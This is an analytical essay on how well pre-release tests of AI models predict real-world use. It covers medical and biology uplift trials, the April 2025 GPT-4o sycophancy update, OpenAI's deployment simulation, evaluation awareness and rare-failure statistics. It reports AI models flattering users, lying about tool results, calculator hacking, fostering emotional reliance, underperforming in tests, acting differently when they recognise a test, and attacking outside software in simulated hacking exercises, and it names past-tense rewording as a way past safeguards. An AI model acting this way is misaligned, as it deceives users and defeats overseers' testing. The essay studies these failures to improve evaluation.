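*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on what each patient should do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

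The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one of the doctors' conditions came up.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
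|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models were less good at choosing a course of action. Alone, they were right in 56.3% of cases on average, while people using them were right in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose a course of action about as well as the people with models and was better at naming relevant conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

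Part of the loss came from people giving the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

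Participants then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Their shorter lists may explain some of the drop shown in the table, since an answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition.

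Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly. The researchers also replaced the participants with a second model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their success on individual cases was unrelated to that of real people. Their success at choosing a course of action was only weakly related. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of case and model, all ten were right or all ten were wrong.

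OpenAI's simulated conversations about mental health may share this weakness. The model's replies depend on what the simulated user writes, and real users may leave out more or explain themselves less clearly.

The participants in the medical trial were paid £2.25 each and worked from a written description rather than an illness of their own. Real patients have more reason to press for a better answer, but they have no description to copy from. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises medical tests that begin only after someone has put the problem into words. Doctors do much of that work by asking questions. In an older study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the conversation matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients. A model that questioned its users well might therefore close much of the gap between its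 own score and theirs. The three models in the trial were in use in 2024, and Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether better models would help people more or only widen that gap.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Companies also worry that a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. High scores on biology questions contribute to this concern. In 2025, a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a set of troubleshooting questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models of that time helped novices with physical laboratory work.

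The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks without human guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions. The main measure was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks.

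Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the two rates almost equal. The ratio of the rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such a hard sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

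The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, if 50 of 1,000 novices would succeed at a task without a model, about 71 would succeed with one, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 131.

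The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial does not show that the models helped. It also includes gains that could matter a great deal. Twenty-one extra successes per thousand would be alarming for a step towards a weapon. There were some signs of a benefit. The analysis gave an 85.5% probability of at least a small one, and people with models completed 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps at a higher rate than people without them. The trial makes it unlikely that these models would give these novices a very large gain, such as tenfold per task, within eight weeks.

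Practice with the models did not obviously improve participants' results. On the one task with enough successes to compare, heavier users of the models did no better than lighter ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants became less confident that the models were helping them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better than text does.

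The trial is weak evidence about 2026 models. It began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end. Developers have since released more capable models, and novices have had another year to learn how to use them. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 reflects uncertainty in the estimate for mid-2025 models, but doesn't account for later improvements. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with additional tools built around the models.

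When the work stays on a computer, models seem to help novices much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. With models of about the same age as those in the laboratory trial, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

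The figures of 4.16 and 1.42 are not directly comparable, because the trials used different people, tasks and measures of success. Still, the difference fits the idea that a model's help with written answers carries over only partly to physical work. Even at a computer, novices did not make full use of the models' capability, since the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help.

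### Capabilities that appear after the test

Tests can also understate what people will achieve with a model, because users may later give it better prompts, more tools or more time than the evaluators did.

In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or choosing the best of several answers. They measured each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*:

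gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the computing power that would have been needed to reach the same improved score without the technique. For example, researchers taught Toolformer, a small model, to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20.

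Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and adapting a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. The estimates are rough, since Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and a technique that greatly improves a model's performance on arithmetic may not improve its performance on biology at all.

More recently, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They allowed the models far more *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write, than usual. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million. The models could also submit answers repeatedly and summarise their earlier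 work when it became too long.

Larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics, expert questions and command-line tasks, with smaller gains on other benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. An evaluator who repeats the same short test every year may therefore miss a growing part of what models can do.

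Some of these gains depend on feedback that users may not have. In one version of the experiment, the model was told after each attempt whether its answer was correct. A hacker often gets similar feedback, because a break-in either works or fails, but someone who asks a chatbot to diagnose a headache usually does not.

Test results also depend on the *scaffold*, the program that gives a model tools, keeps its notes and organises its work into steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares three scaffolds across five models, points out that published scores don't separate the model's ability from the scaffold's effect. METR therefore treats its estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete as reasonable lower bounds. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its test conditions is only a claim about one test setup.

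*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) discusses what a developer should do given that an outsider with better tools or more computing power may get more out of a model than the developer did. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for this and restrict access. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it gives up that control, so it should try harder to bring out dangerous capabilities in tests before release.

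Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures would start while a model is still below the level people consider dangerous. Toxicologists can base such margins on paired studies of hundreds of chemicals, but AI developers have no comparable studies.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that AI systems often perform impressively in tests before release but less well in real conditions, a mismatch it calls the *evaluation gap*. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

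They blame some of the gap on the tests themselves. A model may find the right answer to a multiple-choice question through a shortcut, or may have seen the question during training. Even a model that scores well without either advantage may cause problems the test does not cover. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models then made errors, including unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Evaluators also can't foresee every use. For example, rewriting a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a model's safeguards.

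Many studies of people at work find that AI makes them more productive, but one found that it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, even though they believed it was making them faster. Asking users whether a model helps them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they achieve.

Bengio and colleagues mostly describe tests that overstate what models can do, but they recognise that tests can also understate it. Reasoning models can do more when they get more computing power after release, and some models in experiments have performed below their ability during tests. Results also vary with the exact prompts and examples, so evaluators struggle to prove that a model cannot do something dangerous.

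### When each error is likelier

Testing a model alone is more likely to overstate its effect in practice when an ordinary person has to do an important part of the work. The evidence for this is strongest where users have to supply information the model lacks, choose among its suggestions or use their hands. Testing is more likely to understate the effect when the model can do most of the task itself and check whether it has succeeded, as in much of programming and hacking. Users can then get better results by giving the model more time or better tools, without becoming more skilled themselves.

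The longer a model has been out, the more likely it is that a test before release underestimated what people can do with it. At first, most people may use the model through a chat window, but a year later someone may have built a tool that makes it much more useful. McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget within an experiment and did not follow a released model through a year of use, so their results don't show how quickly such gains appear. Still, for harms that depend on capability, a small effect at release is weak evidence of a small effect later.

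A trial's average result is a useful guide for medical advice, where the typical patient matters most. But a few skilled people could do most of the damage in biological or cyber attacks, and an average over 153 novices can miss them entirely. The obstacles that prevent harm in most cases may not apply to these people, just as they did not apply to the terfenadine patients who took a second drug.

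Overestimating how much a model helps its users makes attackers look more dangerous than they are and a medical chatbot look safer than it is. A company that saw only the 94.9% average for models working alone would have had no reason to suspect that people using the models would name relevant conditions less often than people without them.

A low score on a test for a dangerous capability is reassuring only if the evaluators gave the model tools, time and prompts at least as good as those a determined user would have. Even then, the score gives little information about harms that require no advanced capability, such as a user's gradual loss of skill.

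## From behaviour in tests to behaviour after release

More time for testing helps find a problem only if the tests are capable of detecting it. When a model passes its tests and then misbehaves in use, critics often blame rushed testing, and they are sometimes right.

### Three reasons why a test misses a behaviour

Sometimes nobody tested for the behaviour that causes harm after release. Suppose a bank tests its new chatbot for rudeness and wrong account balances, and after the launch the chatbot encourages customers to take out loans they can't afford. If the bank had run the same tests for another month, it would have learned more about rudeness and wrong balances but still not discovered the problem with loans.

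In other cases, evaluators look for the right behaviour but use inputs unlike those of real use. The bank's staff might test loan advice with tidy questions that list a customer's income and debts. Real customers ramble, forget to mention a credit card and ask vaguely whether they should go ahead. More tidy questions would give the bank a more precise estimate of how the model answers tidy questions, but not of how it answers real customers.

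A test can also be too short. The chatbot might give sound advice for 50 messages and poor advice after that, or it might fail once in 100,000 conversations. A longer or larger test of the same kind could find these problems, which are the only ones missed because the test is short.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three similar conditions for inferring from a test how a model will behave in use. The sample must be large enough, the inputs must represent real use, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the model rather than skill at passing that test. All three assume that evaluators have chosen the right behaviour to measure.

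### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this got past the company's checks.

The trouble began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more replies that score highly. The update made several changes, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

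OpenAI then checked the update in several ways:

- In offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, the model generally did well, including on behaviour.
- Safety tests looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, a small number of ordinary users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

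None of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company weighed the experts' unease against the good results and released the update.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported for the New York Times that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version than to the other versions. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to praise people and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, there was a warning and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, but the accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed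 a suitable test in 2022.

Users complained at once. One asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and the next day it began restoring an older version.

If users could see the flattery in their first conversations, a short test could have found it too. An evaluator could have given the model 50 bad business ideas in an afternoon and counted how often it praised them. The case is therefore good evidence that testers can miss an obvious behaviour when they don't measure it, but it does little to show that they needed more time.

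A longer A/B test might even have strengthened the case for release, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model and came back to it. But users might also have tired of the praise after a few weeks. OpenAI withdrew the update too soon for anyone to learn which would have happened. It admitted in its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

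Users noticed the April version's flattery quickly partly because it was so extreme. OpenAI then restored a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. The company kept that version partly because it was better at mathematics and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases can't show how many of the crises flattery caused. But if milder flattery does harm people over months, users might not notice the harm, even though they noticed the April version quickly.

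OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let expert judgement block a release even when the A/B results are good. The new tests should catch a similar update, but not a problem that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI gave no figures on how often its experts have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, which readers would need to judge how much weight that unease deserves.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

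OpenAI has since developed a method that uses ordinary conversations in place of specially written tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Take recent conversations between users and the current model. In each one, choose a user's message at random, keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
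2. Give this opening to the candidate model, the one awaiting release, and have it write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze the instructions for a grader, which is another AI model that decides whether a reply shows a particular misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

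For example, if the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated replies for harassment, the forecast is 20 flagged replies per 100,000 after release. Keeping the grader unchanged prevents a change in the definition of harassment from being mistaken for a change in the model.

The researchers, who work at OpenAI, tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about what a tool had returned. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts and any conversation with an attached file.

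### How good the forecasts were

One measure of success is whether a method correctly predicts that a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Testing both methods on nine categories of forbidden content over three releases gave 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

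Three of the six errors with the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. Neither the old nor the new model had failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without these three ties, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. The ties still show a weakness in the challenging prompts, since a test can't rank models that all pass it. But 13 comparisons are too few to say how large the simulation's advantage is.

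Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table gives six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
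| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. On this scale, forecasting 20 instead of 10 is as large an error as forecasting 200 instead of 100. The correlation overstates how good the forecasts were, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. For the 20 categories of GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts gives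 about 0.87.

Williams and colleagues expected the simulation to beat this "same rate as before" forecast. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate was more stable.

That pattern is of limited use before a release, when an evaluator knows which changes the simulation forecasts but not which rates will change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate then moved in the forecast direction in five of them. Comparing two simulated rates, as the researchers did for their 92% figure, should be more reliable, because errors that affect both simulations partly cancel out.

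The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's real conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. A faithful simulation should have reproduced the real rate of calculator hacking, but this one did not. They suspect the cause was the software used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed the difference. They estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT's environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Testing the method on another release would check that estimate better than further analysis of this one.

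The simulation's error on emotional reliance is the more worrying one for long-term harm. This category covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the model or an exclusive relationship with it. The simulation predicted that the rate of these replies would fall slightly from GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate more than doubled.

The team registered its final forecasts before any member had looked at the outcomes, but did not produce them entirely before GPT-5.4's release. The first set, registered before the release, had no statistically clear advantage over estimates based on the challenging prompts (p = 0.13, meaning that chance alone would produce an advantage this large about 13% of the time). After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. These had a clear advantage (p = 0.006), but it shrank (p = 0.047) when the team corrected an error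 that had made the rival estimates look worse.

There is less evidence on whether the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour, because the researchers knew of only one significant new kind in ChatGPT over the whole period. This was calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. An audit of simulated conversations, run after that release, showed that the method would have found it beforehand.

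### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

A replayed conversation also looks more like real use to the model. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change how it behaves. The model may behave better than it would in use, or worse if it concludes that its actions in a staged situation have no real consequences.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or real use. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reported that it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out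 the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Outside researchers have found that models recognise tests less reliably than this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge transcripts from tests and from real use. They measured the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, although the researchers had picked the questions that worked best for each model. For each of the three companies they compared, the newest model was the best at telling tests from real use.

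A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested without being asked. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned that kind of evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, uses a similar comparison to identify unrealistic tests. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

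The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that remarks about being tested had little causal effect on how several openly available models behaved. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one safety test. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested changed its behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions in different models. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness with a standard adjustment.

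In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes a target is fake, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking actions outside their task. According to OpenAI, the institute was still investigating.

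More realistic inputs can make a model less likely to suspect a test, but they don't always remove the suspicion. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some dangerous behaviour is possible only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, even if evaluators had prepared the details carefully. Replaying ordinary conversations doesn't help much, because they rarely contain such tasks.

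Replays are also harder to make realistic when a model uses tools. When OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding tasks with Astra, another model simulated the tools' responses, because giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the replay is meant to predict. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which was done by a mixture of models. Such awareness was still much less common in Astra's replays than in its staged tests by Apollo Research, where the rate was 41% to 51%.

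Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in these replays, and 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had expressed suspicion. Expressed suspicion therefore does not explain Astra's better result, but the models might have had suspicions they did not express, which could explain it.

### From a rate of behaviour to harm

OpenAI graded its own models on private conversations, using another OpenAI model as the grader. The company had validated its graders, but checking the forecast after release can't reveal behaviour that they consistently miss. A grader that misses half of all manipulative replies will do so both before and after release, so the forecast may look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low.

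Outsiders can repeat part of the work with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models. In the main study's comparison, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat gave much worse forecasts for the behaviours most closely tied to tool use and long tasks, which are scarce in old chats.

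Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. They compared the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to bring out serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order matched in 53 of 55 pairs, so artificial tests may rank models well. But both rankings may depend mostly on common faults, such as invented facts, and reflect little of the rarer, more serious ones. An OpenAI model was again the judge, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured its own company's models.

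The simulation also covers only the next reply. The user wrote the last message in response to the old model, and nobody responds to the new model, so the method can't capture changes over a long conversation. It is also unlikely to detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

OpenAI could have found the flattery in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o by replaying ordinary conversations with the updated model, provided someone had decided to count flattery as misbehaviour. The 20 categories of misbehaviour in the 2026 study don't include simple flattery.

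For GPT-5.4, the check after release covered only real conversations from 7 to 21 days after launch. With earlier models, the median variation in a category's rate within a single release was larger than the median change from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation. A forecast that is accurate in the third week may therefore be wrong by the third month, even if the model has the same name.

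Finally, predicting a model's behaviour correctly is different from predicting harm. About one in 3,100 of GPT-5.4's replies encouraged emotional reliance (32.1 per 100,000). Because the researchers sampled messages instead of people, someone who talks to ChatGPT all day counts for more than someone who uses it once a week. The same rate could mean that many users received one such reply each, or that a small number received them every day. The researchers did not record what happened to any of these users, either when they made the forecast or when they later checked it.

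## Rare failures and the number of uses

A failure that happens once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a test of a few thousand, but a popular chatbot may produce it every day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect that behaviour testers had practically no chance of seeing will occur regularly after release. For such failures, exposure is measured by the number of uses, and simple algebra gives the limit of what a test that finds no failures can rule out.

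### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails in a fixed share p of its conversations, and that each conversation is an independent trial, like a roll of a die. The chance that n test conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who has seen no failures knows n but not p. They can still work out the largest p that would give a clean result at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

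The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. So −np ≈ −3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if n trials produce no failures, 3/n is an upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to doctors who read or report complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a certain complication can say only that its rate is probably below 5%.

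If an AI model completes 10,000 test conversations without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At a million conversations a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million test conversations without a failure. A single failure in the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

It is also hard to distinguish a good model from a much better one with a small test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares success rates of 99.9% and 99.999%, which mean 1,000 and 10 failures per million uses. In a test of 1,000 conversations, the worse model would have a 37% chance of showing no failures, and the better one would have a 99% chance.

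The failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later calculations as a precaution can backfire. For example, if one model passes 10,000 conversations and another passes 1,000, the second model's bound is ten times as high only because its test was shorter. A company that treated the bounds as estimates might reject the safer model.

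The paper recommends using other knowledge about the rate as well. Suppose similar earlier models failed twice in 100,000 conversations. An evaluator who gave that record full weight could pool it with the 10,000 clean conversations and estimate 2 failures in 110,000, or about 18 a day. But the new model may not resemble the old ones. For instance, calculator hacking was about three times as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2.

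### A hundred patients for a year

Drug regulators openly accept a bound of this kind. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs that people take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. Under the guideline, which the agency still lists as current, companies should give the drug to about 1,500 people in total. Usually 300 to 600 of them should take it for six months, and 100 for at least a year.

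If none of those 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the guideline counts this as reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year. The 3% comes from the rule of three with n = 100. If a million people later took the drug, 3% would be 30,000 people. Under the guideline, trials before approval are not expected to characterise events that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

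These small numbers rest partly on a judgement about how soon adverse effects appear. According to the guideline, the available information, though incomplete, suggests that most first appear within a few months. The guideline requires a larger or longer study when animal tests, related drugs or the drug's behaviour in the body suggest that harm may appear late or grow with time.

For AI models, the right value of n depends on what evaluators count. If 100 people each had ten conversations a day with a model for a year, they would produce 365,000 conversations. If none of these showed a failure, the rule of three would give a bound of about 1 in 120,000 per conversation. But for a harm that develops in a person over the year, such as a loss of skill, n would be 100 and the bound would be 3%. A computer could run 365,000 test conversations much faster, but n would be zero for the harm that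 takes a year to develop in a person.

### The risk to one person

The same algebra gives the chance that one user meets at least one failure in n conversations:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, someone who has ten conversations a day for a year (n = 3,650) has about a 3.6% chance of at least one failure. For someone who talks to the model once a week, the chance is about 0.05%. Over ten years, the daily user's chance rises to about 31%.

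The table applies the formula to the highest failure rate consistent with a test that found no failures. Its last column gives the chance that a user who has ten conversations a day encounters a failure within a year.

| Clean test conversations | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million conversations | Chance for one user in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | over 99.9% |
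| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 | 1.1% |

Even after 10,000 test conversations without a particular failure, testers can't rule out that two-thirds of heavy users will encounter it within a year. The harm depends on the kind of failure. A single piece of bad advice about an overdose may kill someone, while an invented restaurant does little damage.

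### When conversations resemble each other

One person's conversations are rarely independent of each other. A man with a heart condition may ask about the same tablets every week, in much the same words. If the model is wrong about those tablets, he may get a wrong answer every time, while another user never gets one.

Suppose a million people each have ten conversations a day, and the model fails in 1 in 100,000 conversations on average. If everyone faces the same independent risk, there will be 36,500 failures in a year, and about 36,000 people will experience at least one. At the other extreme, the model fails in every conversation with ten people and never with anyone else. The yearly total is the same, but each of those ten people experiences 3,650 failures. The formula therefore overstates how many people experience a failure when risk differs between users, and it doesn't give the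 number of failures per person, which matters most for harms that grow with repetition.

Small differences in wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. The chance of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one request to Phi-4, it was about one in a million with one wording and 19% with another. A user whose usual phrasing happens to make harmful answers more likely may therefore face a risk far above the average.

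Repeating a request also reveals failures that don't appear in a single answer. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Resemblance between test conversations weakens the rule of three too. If evaluators build 10,000 conversations from 100 templates, they have tried far fewer than 10,000 different situations. Survey statisticians use a rough correction:

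effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of conversations per template, and r is the correlation between results from the same template, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. With m = 100 and r = 0.1, the 10,000 conversations give about as much information as 920 independent ones. At a million conversations a day, the bound rises from 300 failures a day to about 3,300.

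### Forecasting failures that no test has found

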